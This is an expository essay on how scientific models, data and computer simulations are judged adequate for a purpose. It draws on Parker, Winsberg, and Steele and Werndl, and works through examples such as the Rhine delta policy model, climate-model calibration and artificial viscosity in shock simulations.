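An evaluator tests an adequacy hypothesis, the claim that a given model is adequate for a given purpose in a given type of use. She can begin by examining how the model is built. Some climate models have a slab ocean, which has no internal currents, and that alone is enough to reject them for studying how ocean currents will change as greenhouse gases rise. Evidence from a model's construction is weaker when it favors adequacy. If a species of mouse shares certain biochemical pathways with humans and is easy to keep in the laboratory,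 a researcher can be somewhat more confident that studying it will show whether a drug will work in people.

She can also examine the model's components. Engineers sometimes require in advance that a component's results stay within, say, 5 percent of the observed values. But large errors in one component are not necessarily evidence against the whole model, because another component may compensate for them, or the model's users may correct its output afterwards, as weather forecasters do for known biases.

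A direct test tries the model on a sample of the uses in question. Suppose that "very likely" means nine times in ten, and that forecasters using the model have called nine storms out of ten correctly. If the storms are independent, this record is about 40 times as probable for a model that is right nine times in ten as for one that is right half the time, but only 1.4 times as probable as for one that is right eight times in ten. Ten storms are therefore enough to detect a very poor model, but too few to reliably distinguish an adequate model from one that falls slightly short. The record is also weaker evidence that the model is adequate if the storms were unusually easy to predict.

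Direct tests are often undesirable or impossible. Engineers do not want to wait for a reactor to leak before they learn whether they can predict where the radioactive material will go. Climate scientists project the climate under several scenarios for future emissions, at most one of which will come about. In such cases, evaluators test the model indirectly by examining how well it performs in other uses. The engineers might simulate how other substances spread at other sites. If those sites are flat and the reactor stands among hills, a good result supports the model only weakly, and it can be hard to judge how much support it gives.

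Evaluators then have to combine this evidence, and Parker reports that they usually leave that step implicit. Christoph Baumberger, Reto Knutti and Gertrude Hirsch Hadorn listed considerations for and against a model's adequacy in 2017 but said little about how to weigh them. A Bayesian can multiply the tests' likelihood ratios only if the tests are independent given each hypothesis. If two such tests each favour adequacy by three to one, together they favour it by nine to one. If the second test merely repeats the first in another form, the combined ratio is still three to one. If one test is of a component and the other is of the whole model containing it, the combined ratio is somewhere in between, and nobody has a general rule for calculating it.

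### Choosing water policies for the Rhine delta

The Dutch government has to protect the Rhine delta from floods and keep it supplied with fresh water while the climate changes by an unknown amount. In *Fit for purpose?*, Haasnoot, van Deursen and colleagues (2014) built and evaluated a metamodel to help it choose by screening and ranking "pathways", which are sequences of policy actions, over the rest of the century. A metamodel is a simplified physical model, in this case meant to run fast enough to test many policies under many possible futures.

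Speed mattered a good deal. In related work for the government's Delta Programme, *Preparing the Dutch delta for future droughts* (ter Maat, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2014) reports that a complex model of the water system took three days to simulate one year and more than 100 days to simulate a 35-year series. *Model Evaluation* describes the Rhine study as serving a five-year programme of work. About 17 of these 35-year simulations could be run one after another in five years, but testing ten policies under ten climate scenarios would require a hundred.

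The team accepted some inaccuracy in return. According to Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, the modellers worked out the conditions of adequacy with stakeholders and tolerated errors too small to affect the decision. Suppose one policy avoids 40 million euros of flood damage and another avoids 25 million. An error of 5 million in either figure cannot reverse their order. If the second policy avoided 35 million, the same error could produce a tie, and any larger error could reverse the order.

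Haasnoot and colleagues expressed the required accuracy as yes-or-no questions. In one check that Parker describes, they used observations from past years to test whether the model's water-distribution component correctly placed the levels of some important lakes above or below the point where serious damage begins. They also compared the model's results with those of more complex models. They could not test its long-range predictions directly, so they changed things in the model, such as the dikes, and asked experts and stakeholders whether the resulting fall in flood damage was plausible. Parker adds that they also valued the model's transparency and adaptability because they wanted to explore policies with stakeholders.

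Haasnoot's team concluded that the model was fit for screening and ranking, and that a complex model could supply detail later. This is a sensible way to use the two models, and ter Maat and colleagues found something similar. Their fast model was best for finding promising options and for consultation because it gave results immediately. Their complex model was better for assessing regional measures, and people in the regions recognized their own areas more easily in it. But Parker points out that Haasnoot's team did not explain why answering yes to each of their questions was enough to show that the model was fit for these uses. The plausibility checks are also weaker than the comparison with past lake levels, because a model built on the experts' beliefs about dikes would pass them even if those beliefs were false.

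A model that is adequate for one kind of ranking may not be adequate for another. Suppose a model overstates all flood damage by 20 percent. It will still rank policies correctly by the damage they avoid, but it can misrank them by net benefit. If one policy avoids 40 million euros of damage at a cost of 32 million, and another avoids 20 million at a cost of 10 million, their true net benefits are 8 and 10 million, so the cheaper policy is better. The model puts the net benefits at 48 − 32 = 16 million and 24 − 10 = 14 million, so a minister who trusted it because it ranks avoided damage correctly would choose the wrong policy.

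Improving a model can also make it less fit for some purposes. The Dutch National Water Model has had frequent updates to meet changing requirements, and according to Mens (2021), stakeholders increasingly find it "too slow and too complex". Added realism may be what a later user wants, but it doesn't help someone who needs an answer during a meeting.

### Climate models that warmed too much

Climate scientists faced a harder decision with the results of CMIP6, the sixth round of a project in which modelling groups around the world run the same experiments. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual warming of the Earth's surface after a doubling of carbon dioxide. For decades most estimates had been between about 1.5 and 4.5 degrees Celsius, but many new models gave higher values. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference abstract, describes the dilemma. The models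 came from respected groups, represented physical processes in sophisticated ways and performed more than acceptably on a range of measures. Their developers thought them at least as good as the previous generation. But the usual practice of "model democracy", which gives each model's results equal weight, would have raised estimates of future warming substantially.

After further evaluation, scientists gave some of the models less weight, or none, when they estimated future warming, but not when they estimated some other variables. This is consistent because a model can be adequate for one purpose and not for another. For example, a model may reach two degrees of warming decades too early and still give a fair picture of how rainfall differs in a world that is two degrees warmer.

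If a climate model warms too fast because it simulates clouds badly, the same fault could spoil its rainfall, so scientists need evidence about its rainfall before keeping it for that purpose. A high climate sensitivity is a poor reason to reject the model for projecting warming if the only support for the old range is that older models agreed on it. Scientists need evidence that doesn't come from those models, such as measured warming or the climates of the distant past.

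### Lucky successes and cancelling errors

On Parker's first definition, a coin is adequate for predicting tomorrow's surge if the toss happens to give the right answer. This permissiveness does little harm as long as nobody relies on the coin again. Trust depends on the second definition, which Parker thinks a model could hardly satisfy by luck. If forecasters succeed in nearly all of a wide range of uses, the model probably has properties that help them systematically. She adds that the type of use must cover more than a few possible instances. Otherwise, a developer could narrow it after the event to include only the storms that the model predicted correctly.

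A model can still be right for the wrong reasons. Suppose a surge program overstates the rise due to wind by 10 percent and understates the rise due to low air pressure by 40 percent. In a storm where the wind really contributes 2.4 metres and the pressure 0.6, the program gives

2.64 + 0.36 = 3.00 metres,

which is exactly right. The errors cancel whenever the wind contributes four times as much as the pressure. If nearly all dangerous storms at this harbour are like that, the program is adequate there, and an evaluator who rejected it for its poor treatment of pressure would have made a mistake.

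At another harbour the water is deep close to the shore, so the wind piles up less of it. There the wind and the pressure contribute 0.6 metres each. The surge is 1.2 metres, but the program gives 1.02, so if the danger level is 1.1 metres the forecasters issue no warning. The program's errors cancelled at the first harbour only because of the conditions there. The forecasters could foresee this failure if they had tested the two contributions separately, but not from the program's record at the first harbour alone. Similarly, Parker argues that an accurate model should fit the observations in every respect it represents, but an adequate one may have small errors throughout or large ones that cancel. An evaluator therefore cannot say how well a component should fit until she has a hypothesis about what makes the model adequate.

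Users who object to cancelling errors can also make avoiding them part of the purpose. Parker allows goals such as predicting an event for roughly the right reasons, by taking account of the main factors that determine it. The program with the cancelling errors fails that purpose even at the first harbour. Parker denies only that more accuracy always makes a model a better tool. She accepts that highly accurate models are desirable for many purposes and that accurate representation can itself be the purpose.

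### When nobody can tell

Joel Katzav argued in 2014 that evaluators often cannot find out whether climate models are adequate for predicting long-term changes to within a stated margin. He proposed that they instead ask whether a model's results are "real possibilities", very roughly outcomes that we have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is another, easier purpose, and that evaluators are in a better position to judge whether a model is adequate for it.

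This saves the view, but the result is weaker. An engineer who learns that a surge of four metres is possible still does not know how likely it is, or whether a higher wall is worth its cost. Some decisions, though, do not require knowing how likely each outcome is. The Dutch plan that ter Maat and colleagues describe commits the government only to short-term actions. It names signs to watch, such as low river discharges, and trigger values at which officials should take the next action or reconsider the plan. A government that plans this way needs a model that covers the futures it may face, but it can wait for measurements to show which one is coming. If models are inadequate even for a purpose of that kind, Parker thinks the problem is the state of our knowledge, and an evaluator who says so at least avoids false confidence.

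### Who sets the standard

Adequacy hypotheses also bear on an older dispute about whether ethical, social and political values have a place in assessing a scientific hypothesis. According to the value-free ideal, they do not. Lusk and Elliott argue that if assessment aims only to evaluate truth, then only indicators of truth are relevant to it. Anyone who wants to admit such values therefore has to hold that assessment has further goals.

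Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure we need to be of a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. One of his examples was the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. A manufacturer needs stronger evidence for it if the buckles are for car seats than if they are for trousers. Richard Jeffrey objected that no single verdict on a hypothesis can suit all its uses. A doctor deciding whether to give a polio vaccine to a child and a vet deciding whether to give it to a monkey need different levels of assurance about the same hypothesis, that the vaccine is safe.

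Lusk and Elliott would replace the one hypothesis, that the batch is free of defects, with two about whether that claim is adequate for a given purpose. Someone can say that it is adequate for making trouser belts and inadequate for making seat belts without seeming to contradict themselves. Lusk and Elliott apply the same idea to a fast method of chemical risk assessment that California tested. The method was vastly faster than the standard one, but it declared slightly more safe chemicals harmful and slightly more harmful ones safe. If the purpose is effective regulation, speed matters because a chemical stays on the market until someone has assessed it. A method must be both as fast and as accurate as the purpose requires, so Lusk and Elliott reject the idea that speed "trumps" accuracy. When two methods meet both conditions, the regulator can ask which combination of speed and accuracy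 suits the purpose better.

Judging adequacy involves values even when the purpose looks purely predictive. Suppose the surge passes the danger level in 5 storms out of 100. A program that always answers "no" is then right 95 percent of the time, and if "very likely" means 90 percent, it counts as adequate on Parker's second definition. To exclude it, the forecasters need separate standards for missed floods and false alarms. They can't work out from the records of past storms how many needless evacuations are acceptable to avoid missing one flood. Someone who answers to the people living by the harbour should decide that.

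Once those standards are set, whether the model meets them is a matter of fact, and wanting it to meet them is not evidence that it does. Lusk and Elliott suggest that this could satisfy both sides of the dispute. They expect critics to reply that scientists still have to decide when the evidence for adequacy is strong enough, and that the consequences of a mistake matter there too. The critics seem to be right, because requiring a 90 percent success rate does not determine how sure scientists must be that the model reaches it.

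### Data that are good enough

Models are judged partly by comparing them with data, which are also imperfect. In *Data Models, Representation, and Adequacy-for-Purpose*, Bokulich and Parker (2021) propose that data, like models, be judged by whether they are adequate for a particular purpose. Suppose a rain gauge holds 35 millimetres, but wind has kept some of the rain out, and a correction for wind gives 41, which is slightly too high. Neither figure is exactly right, but a meteorologist can use the first to establish that more than 10 millimetres fell and the second to establish that less than 100 fell.

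They add a notion of adequacy that depends on the user's resources. If adding up the gauge's weekly readings gives the year's rainfall to within 8 percent, the readings used in that way are adequate for an estimate to within 10 percent but not for one to within 5. If the meteorologist also has good wind records and a reliable formula for the loss, she may be able to reach 5 percent. In that case the readings are adequate for the stricter purpose, given what she has.

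Errors in data can cancel, too. A researcher who wants to know whether an asteroid killed the dinosaurs needs to know whether the impact and the extinction happened at the same time. Suppose that both happened 66 million years ago, and that the decay constant she uses to date the samples is 3 percent too low. She would date both events to about 68 million years ago and correctly conclude that they coincided. If she had dated just one of them by a method without this error, they would have seemed two million years apart.

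The purpose also determines which defects are worth correcting. Shaun Marcott and colleagues reconstructed the Earth's temperature over the past 11,300 years from records at 73 sites, partly to learn how unusual recent temperatures are. Their method smoothed out short warm and cold spells, which could make the present look more unusual than it is. They tested the method on artificial data containing such spells, estimated how much variation it missed, and corrected for it. The correction lowered the share of the period that was cooler than recent temperatures from 82 percent to about 72 percent.

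Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, objects that the people who generate data are often not the people who use them, which can keep adequacy for purpose from being a good way to evaluate data. The example comes from microbiome bioinformatics, where researchers use software to identify the microbes in a sample from their DNA. Suppose a laboratory discards very rare sequences because most of them are copying errors. The resulting table may be excellent for comparing the common species in two groups of patients but useless for finding a rare one. The laboratory cannot check the table against a purpose it doesn't yet know about, and a later user may not know what the laboratory discarded.

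The objection doesn't refute the definitions, because the table is still adequate or inadequate for the later user's purpose. It does count against the advice to evaluate data by them, since nobody may know both the purpose and how the data were produced. Users far from the original work can sometimes know both. Bokulich and Parker describe how Kevin Lewis and colleagues measured gravity using readings from the motion sensors that the Mars rover Curiosity used for navigation, after recalibrating the readings and correcting for other influences. From these measurements they inferred that the rock beneath the rover was too porous ever to have lain under five kilometres of sediment. They had the readings and knew enough about the sensors to correct them, whereas a biologist who downloads only the finished table of microbes cannot restore the discarded sequences.

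## How simulation results earn trust

Forecasters can test a storm surge program against past storms, but astrophysicists who simulate the inside of an exploding star have very little to compare their results with. They also have no exact solution to check against, because nobody can solve the equations by hand. A computer simulation, in the narrow sense, is a program that works out step by step how a mathematical model behaves. More broadly, the term covers everything scientists do to build the program, run it and draw conclusions from its output, and a mistake at any of these stages can spoil the result.

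### From equations to a result

To model a storm surge, scientists simplify the theory of fluids to the shallow-water equations. If these equations leave out something that matters at the harbour, even a perfect calculation will give the wrong surge. A computer cannot handle a continuous sea, so the modellers discretize the equations, replacing the sea with a grid of cells and time with a series of steps, which introduces discretization error. Gusts and small waves are too small for the grid to represent, so the program estimates the wind's drag on the water with a formula called a parameterization. If that formula is based on moderate winds, it may fail in a hurricane.

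A programmer then writes the code and may introduce bugs. The computer keeps only a fixed number of digits, which causes round-off error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) adds that the same algorithm can give different results with a different compiler or computer. Someone then has to interpret a huge set of numbers, usually with the help of pictures, and may mistake a side effect of the grid for a real current.

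The falling body whose speed obeys dv/dt = g − kv shows what discretization does. The simplest method treats the acceleration as constant during each step of length Δt:

v(next) = v + (g − kv)Δt.

With k again at 0.1 per second, the exact speed after one second is 9.34 metres per second. A single one-second step gives 9.81, two half-second steps give 9.56, and ten steps of a tenth of a second give 9.38. Halving the step roughly halves the error. When modellers have no exact solution, they look for this kind of convergence as they refine the grid. But the calculation becomes unstable with steps of 25 seconds. It gives speeds of 245, −123 and 429 metres per second, so the calculated body is moving upward after the second step, although the exact speed levels off at 98.

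A method is consistent if the error it makes in one step vanishes as the steps shrink, and stable if its results stay within fixed bounds. Jebeile and Ardourel explain in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism* that, by a theorem of Peter Lax, a linear finite-difference method with both properties converges to the exact solution. The equations of fluid flow are nonlinear, so simulations of storms and stars usually have no such guarantee.

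### A false viscosity

A strong shock wave in ordinary air is less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A program would need 10¹⁸ cells, each a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide, to resolve one inside a ten-centimetre cube. With one-millimetre cells it would need only a million, but these are too wide to resolve the shock, and the first computer simulations of shocks, at Los Alamos, produced spurious ripples behind the front.

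The physicist Rudolf Peierls had already suggested a remedy to John von Neumann in a letter of March 1944: "assuming a viscosity very much larger than the actual". Margolin and Lloyd-Ronning (2022), in *Artificial Viscosity*, credit Robert Richtmyer with working the idea out in 1948. In modern notation, the program adds to the pressure a term

q = cρ(Δx)²(du/dx)²,

where ρ is the density, Δx the width of a cell, u the velocity of the fluid and c a number that the user chooses, often about 2. This spreads the shock over three or four cells. With one-millimetre cells, the simulated shock is thousands of times too thick, and its thickness depends on the grid, which has nothing to do with the air.

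The falsehood does little damage elsewhere because of the conservation laws. For an observer moving with a steady shock, gas flows in with density ρ₁, speed u₁ and pressure p₁, and flows out with ρ₂, u₂ and p₂. Conservation of mass and momentum requires

ρ₁u₁ = ρ₂u₂,  p₁ + ρ₁u₁² = p₂ + ρ₂u₂²,

and conservation of energy gives a third equation. Viscosity acts only where the speed changes, so it vanishes on both sides of the shock and does not appear in these equations. In air, a shock travelling at twice the speed of sound therefore multiplies the pressure by 4.5 and the density by 2.7, whatever the viscosity. The square in Richtmyer's formula also keeps q small away from the shock. Where the speed changes by 100 metres per second from one cell to the next, q is 10,000 times as large as where it changes by 1.

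According to *Astrophysical Smooth Particle Hydrodynamics* (2009), von Neumann and Richtmyer required the shock layer to be about as thick as the smallest length the program could resolve. They also required the layer to have no noticeable effect outside itself and the jump across it to be correct on larger scales. A physicist can use such a program to find the pressure behind a shock, but not to study the shock's interior.

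The argument from conservation assumes a steady shock. If the cells vary in size, the simulated shock changes thickness as it travels, and the program may calculate the wrong jump. When a shock bounces off a wall, the program also makes the gas beside the wall too hot. In 1978 William Noh traced this error to the differential equations that include q, so it is not just a fault of the discretization. An engineer who wants the temperature of the wall needs to know about this error, even if the program has predicted pressures well elsewhere.

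### Credentials besides theory

Winsberg (2003), in *Simulated Experiments*, uses simulations of shocks to argue that theory alone does not give people sufficient grounds to accept a simulation's results as credible, because the programmers start from the theory of fluids but add assumptions that contradict it. Comparison with data is not sufficient either, since scientists often run simulations because they lack data. They also rely on pen-and-paper results, physical intuition, benchmark cases with known answers, and the track record of the techniques in the program.

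A technique gains credibility each time it succeeds, and a new model built with it starts with some of that credibility. Winsberg compares this to how scientists came to trust microscopes. His example is the Piecewise Parabolic Method, a later method for calculating shock waves, which physicists have used for laboratory flows, supernovae and supersonic jets.

Winsberg says that the theory of fluids gives a modeller no guidance on how to proceed when the grid cannot resolve a shock. This underrates the theory, because the conservation laws explain why Peierls's trick works. But the method did not come from theory alone. In 1955 Rolf Landshoff added a second term, proportional to the velocity gradient, to the artificial viscosity q to remove the remaining ripples. Margolin and Lloyd-Ronning call his theoretical argument substantially incorrect, yet his simulations worked and programmers still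 use the term. Margolin and Lloyd-Ronning also argue that a theory of fluids at finite scales gives artificial viscosity a physical basis. If they are right, it is less of a fiction than Winsberg thinks.

As with any model, a simulation's good record counts only for similar uses. A hundred correct predictions of pressure in open air are very little evidence that it will predict pressure correctly where there are walls.

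### Checking the solution and checking the model

Engineers try to verify a program's solution before they validate the model against its target, but Winsberg doubts that they can keep the two checks apart in practice. With a complex nonlinear model, they can seldom prove that the output is close to the exact solution, so they test the model and its computed solution together against whatever they know about the target. Jebeile and Ardourel quote his conclusion that simulation results are "sanctioned all at once". Modellers sometimes choose equations whose faults offset the discretization error.

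The falling body shows why this is risky. Suppose a modeller sets the friction to 0.19 per second, almost twice its true value, and takes half-second steps. After one second her program gives 9.34 metres per second, which is right to two decimal places. After ten seconds it gives 45, although the true speed is 62. If she has measured the speed only at one second, she cannot detect her mistake from the data. But if she shortens the steps, the program's answer for one second falls towards 8.93, the exact solution of her equation, and she learns that the error from the long steps had cancelled the error in the friction.

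In *The Philosophy of Simulation*, Frigg and Reiss agree with Winsberg that scientists often mix the two checks, but think the two questions are still worth asking separately. Scientists want to use a simulation where they have no data, and they have better reason to do so if they know its success did not come from errors that cancelled each other out.

Margaret Morrison argues that Winsberg also underestimates the mathematical checks. One of them is the method of manufactured solutions, in which a programmer picks an answer and alters the equation to fit it. For the falling body she might pick v = t² and change the equation to

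dv/dt = g − kv + s(t),  with s(t) = 2t + kt² − g.

If the program's output doesn't approach t² as the steps get shorter, the code or the method has a fault. This test catches many mistakes, but it doesn't measure the discretization error in tomorrow's surge forecast, and Morrison concedes that such errors are hard to estimate.

Jebeile and Ardourel conclude that whether modellers can keep the two checks separate depends on the field. Engineers in aerospace and defence often can, and they increasingly use formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving things about programs. Winsberg's description fits many other simulations. Johannes Lenhard adds that modellers must set a program's parameters before they can run it, and may choose the values with the data in mind. Jebeile and Ardourel reply that once the values are fixed, modellers can still repeat both checks, one after the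 other.

### Locating an error in a complex model

Programmers usually divide a large program into modules, such as one for the ocean and one for clouds, so that they can test and repair each separately. In 2010 Lenhard and Winsberg argued that this approach fails for climate models because the modules exchange results throughout the run. The model's behaviour comes from their interaction, so scientists cannot attribute its success or failure to single modules.

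A simple feedback calculation shows the difficulty. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts of heating per square metre. For each degree of warming, the Earth sends about 3.2 more watts back to space, but suppose that extra water vapour holds back 1.3 of them and changes in clouds hold back 0.5. The eventual warming is

3.7 / (3.2 − 1.3 − 0.5) = 2.6 degrees.

The clouds' contribution to the warming depends on the rest of the model, and so does the effect of an error in the cloud module. Adding the cloud term raises the warming from 1.9 to 2.6 degrees when the model includes the water-vapour term, but would raise it only from 1.2 to 1.4 degrees without that term.

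Lenhard's *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2018) argues that parameterization, tuning and kludging gradually make a model's modules less independent. A kludge is a makeshift fix that gets a program working, though its author may not fully understand why. If modellers have adjusted the ocean module to compensate for a fault in the cloud module, a better cloud module can make the whole model worse. Lenhard and Winsberg therefore expected climate models to keep disagreeing.

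They are right that the final output seldom identifies the faulty module. But climate scientists can compare the simulated clouds with satellite measurements, or switch off one feedback at a time, as in the calculation above. Such tests find some errors, but they are much harder to do thoroughly in a model with dozens of interacting processes, where each run may take weeks.

### Whether a simulation is an experiment

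Von Neumann complained that physicists were using wind tunnels as computing devices, to measure the consequences of a theory they did not question. Once computers took over some of this work, people began to call simulation runs experiments. In 2009 Parker argued that a programmed computer is a material system that scientists intervene on and observe. In her view, relevant similarities between the computer and the target system support inferences from one to the other, and the two need not be made of the same material. We can learn more about the planets' orbits from a good simulation of the solar system than from any experiment.

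Morrison puts some simulations on a par with experiments because experiments also rely on models, which physicists need to turn a detector's signals into a result. Giere replied that an experimenter, unlike someone running a simulation, is in causal contact with the system being studied.

Giere's point matters when the theory itself is in doubt. A program that assumes air resistance is proportional to speed prints the same speeds for the falling body whether or not the assumption is true. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and no number of runs can count for or against the assumption, though dropping a stone can. Froude's towing tank is an intermediate case. The water in it had its real viscosity whether or not his formula for friction was right, but he still needed an argument for applying results from the model hull to a full-size liner.

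Parker is right that experiments on stand-ins also need an argument that the stand-in resembles its target. Barberousse and Jebeile (2019), in *How Do the Validations of Simulations and Experiments Compare?*, similarly hold that the material difference between simulations and experiments matters little to the epistemology of validation, although the methods differ greatly. But calling a simulation an experiment doesn't supply the argument because, as Winsberg objects, anyone who treats the computer as a stand-in for a storm has already assumed that the program mimics storms.

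### Old problems and epistemic opacity

Frigg and Reiss think that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. They regard the accuracy of a computer's solutions as a question for mathematicians, and whether the equations represent the target as a question about every model. They note that pen-and-paper models, such as the liquid-drop model of the nucleus, can also have mixed origins. They also deny that mixed origins are in themselves a reason for trust, since some economic models of business cycles have them and are not generally considered reliable. They do accept as new that a simulation can fail because of its algorithm, whereas a model that can be solved by hand fails because of its assumptions.

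Paul Humphreys argued that simulations are epistemically opaque. He defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, and as essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them. A physicist can check every line of a short proof, but checking a program that carries out 10¹⁵ operations would take her more than 30 million years at one operation per second.

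She doesn't need to check them all to have good evidence about the result. She can rerun the simulation with shorter steps, test the program on a problem built to have a known solution, or look at how the program has done before. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend a view of this kind, computational reliabilism, on which scientists are justified in trusting a process that usually gives correct results, even if they cannot see how it works. But John Symons and Jack Horner point out that software errors are not spread at random. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no branches has about a billion possible paths, and a sample of test runs may miss a fault on one of them.

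The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a further objection from Ramón Alvarado (2025), who argues that opacity matters most when someone needs to know how an instrument fails. With the overheated wall, for example, a physicist who understands artificial viscosity can predict where it will cause errors, but someone who knows only that the program is usually right cannot. Humphreys has therefore identified a real limit on what users know. It makes them depend more on indirect evidence, but it does not show that such evidence is worthless.

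### Explaining a machine-learned model

Some climate scientists now use neural networks in place of hand-written parameterizations of clouds. The programmers of a surge model know which equations they meant to solve, but a network's developers train it on data until it predicts well and may not know what rule it has learned. So scientists apply post-hoc explanation methods, which estimate, for example, how much each input contributed to a prediction. They often hope to learn about the phenomenon as well as the network.

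In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that the method cannot provide enough support for this hope. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens, and an explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does. Neither condition guarantees that the model works the way the phenomenon does.

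Suppose a network predicts storm surges from air pressure alone. It could do well on past hurricanes because those with the lowest pressure usually have the strongest winds. A faithful explanation of the network would show that it relies on pressure. But if wind causes four-fifths of the surge, a scientist who concluded that pressure causes most of it would be wrong. Making the network more accurate or the explanation more detailed would not reveal her mistake, because the network could predict surges perfectly, and the explanation could describe the network perfectly, even though wind causes most of the surge.

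A network that also predicted what happens when the wind changes and the pressure doesn't would tell us something about causes, but the scientist would have to check those predictions against storms or experiments in which the two vary separately. Oh and Jin count interventions and independent theory as evidence from outside the explained model, and they accept that an explanation with such support can suggest hypotheses worth testing. The scientist could take the network's reliance on pressure as a reason to study pressure, and then use the equations of fluid flow to calculate how much of the surge it causes.

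## Calibration and the double use of evidence

Calibration means choosing a model's parameters so that its output fits data. Climate scientists usually call it tuning. Developers of a neural network set nearly all its parameters this way, while modellers who write out the physics do so for the few that theory and measurement leave uncertain. Examples are how strongly wind drags on water in a storm surge model and how fast ice crystals fall through a cloud in a climate model.

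*The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) describes how climate modellers calibrate their models. They first settle on the equations and the grid. They give each uncertain parameter a starting value and, ideally, a range that theory or observation supports. Then they choose which observations the model should match, run the model, and adjust the parameters until the mismatch is acceptably small. They may do this for a single parameterization, then for the atmosphere and the ocean separately, and finally for the whole model.

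The main target is the balance between the energy the Earth receives from the Sun, about 340 watts per square metre, and the energy it sends back to space. Changing this balance by one watt typically changes the model's surface temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 degrees. Clouds cool the Earth by about 20 watts, with an uncertainty of several watts, so modellers mostly adjust the clouds. If they make ice crystals fall faster, for example, the model has less ice cloud, absorbs more sunlight and lets more heat escape. In a 2014 survey, 22 of 23 modelling centres reported adjusting parameters to get properties such as this balance right.

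### Worrall's rule

If developers adjust the clouds in a climate model until it matches the observed energy balance, the match is guaranteed. Randall and Wood wrote in 2007 that such agreement "cannot be used to build confidence in that model". In *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (2013), Steele and Werndl found that this view was widespread among climate scientists, who generally took it for granted.

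The philosopher John Worrall counts data as use-novel for a theory if nobody used them to fix its free parameters, even if the data were already known. He argues that data used to fix a parameter support the resulting version of the theory over its other versions, but that this support does not extend to the general theory. For example, planets sometimes seem to move backwards against the stars. Astronomers refined Ptolemy's theory specifically to fit these movements, whereas the movements follow from the basic geometry of Copernicus's theory. On Worrall's rule, they therefore support Copernicus's general theory but not Ptolemy's.

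The rule works well when theories are exact. Suppose the surge at a harbour is h = aw according to one theory and h = bw² according to another, where w is the wind speed in tens of metres per second. Before seeing any data, a modeller thinks that a is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 or 1.2 metres, and b equally likely to be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. A storm with a wind of 30 metres per second then causes a surge of 2.7 metres, which fixes a at 0.9 and b at 0.3. Each theory gave this surge a probability of one in four, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the storm favours neither. A later, use-novel storm can distinguish the theories. If its wind is 10 metres per second and its surge is 0.3 metres, it refutes the linear theory, which predicted 0.9 metres. Steele and Werndl (2016) agree in *Model-Selection Theory* that Bayesian reasoning supports Worrall in special cases like this one.

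### Calibration data that favour one family

Most scientific models allow for error, however, and then no single storm can refute a parameter value outright. Suppose that the surges scatter around the right formula in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Three storms with winds of 10, 20 and 30 metres per second cause surges of 0.2, 1.1 and 2.8 metres. Apart from a constant, the likelihood of each parameter value is

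exp(−S/2σ²) = exp(−2S),

where S is the sum of its squared errors and σ is 0.5. To find how probable the data are on a whole family of models, a Bayesian averages over the parameter values, weighting each by its plausibility before the data came in:

P(E | family) = Σ P(E | value) P(value | family).

With equal weights, the result is:

| Surge predicted at 30 m/s | Linear family | Quadratic family |
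|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |
| 1.8 m | 0.096 | 0.113 |
| 2.7 m | 0.138 | 0.942 |
| 3.6 m | 0.001 | 0.156 |
| Average | 0.059 | 0.303 |

Within the quadratic family, the storms raise the probability that b is 0.3 from 25 to 78 percent. This calibration confirms one parameter value against others. The quadratic family's average is also 5.1 times its rival's, so a modeller who began with even odds should now give the quadratic family a probability of 84 percent. The same storms have therefore calibrated the parameter and confirmed the family against its rival. Steele and Werndl use a linear and a quadratic family in the same way to argue that Worrall's rule fails as a general principle. Both families have the same number of parameters, so the result does not depend on a preference for simplicity.

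The weights matter as well as the fit. Suppose that earlier measurements of wind drag had made it 85 percent likely that b was 0.1, with 5 percent for each of the other values. The quadratic family's average would then fall to 0.061. Its best fit would be as good as before, but the storm data would be hardly any evidence for it over the linear family.

Counting these storms twice in a harmful sense would mean multiplying the odds by 5.1 twice, for a total factor of 26. Steele and Werndl compare this to a detective who suspects a rich lady because of an earring found at the crime scene, then treats the same earring as further evidence against her. Modellers can make this mistake without noticing, for example if they already used the same storms to choose the plausible range for b. They can avoid it by counting the data only once, without setting any aside.

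Climate scientists sometimes use the same data to calibrate a model and to confirm it, without controversy. In Steele and Werndl's example, Willett and colleagues (2007) analysed humidity near the Earth's surface from 1973 to 2003. They used the observations to estimate how strongly humidity had responded to human and to natural influences. The same observations ruled out a human contribution of zero, and so confirmed a model with both influences over one with natural influences alone.

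The argument so far only compares one model with a stated rival. If the true relation between wind and surge is neither linear nor quadratic, both families could be poor guides to the next storm. To know how strongly the data support the quadratic family against every alternative, a modeller would need to know how probable those data are under theories nobody has thought of. Steele and Werndl think this is a serious problem for predictions of the distant climate, but setting aside part of the past record for testing doesn't solve it.

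### The price of extra parameters

A family with more parameters can usually fit a set of data more closely, partly because it can also fit the errors in them. Statisticians call this overfitting. The Akaike information criterion, in its version for small samples, corrects for it by giving each family the score

−(ln L)/n + p/n + p(p + 1)/(n(n − p − 1)),

where L is the likelihood of the best-fitting version, n the number of data points and p the number of parameters. A lower score is better. In an example that Steele and Werndl work through, six data points have to decide whether a formula should use one input or two. The formula with two inputs fits slightly better, with a first term of 3.64 against 3.65. But its penalty for three parameters is 1.50, compared with 0.67 for the other formula's two, so it loses by 5.14 to 4.31.

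The one-input formula also does better in cross-validation. The modeller leaves out one data point, calibrates each formula on the other five, predicts the missing one and repeats this for each point. The predictions are off by 19.0 on average with two inputs and 13.8 with one. She then calibrates the one-input formula on all six points.

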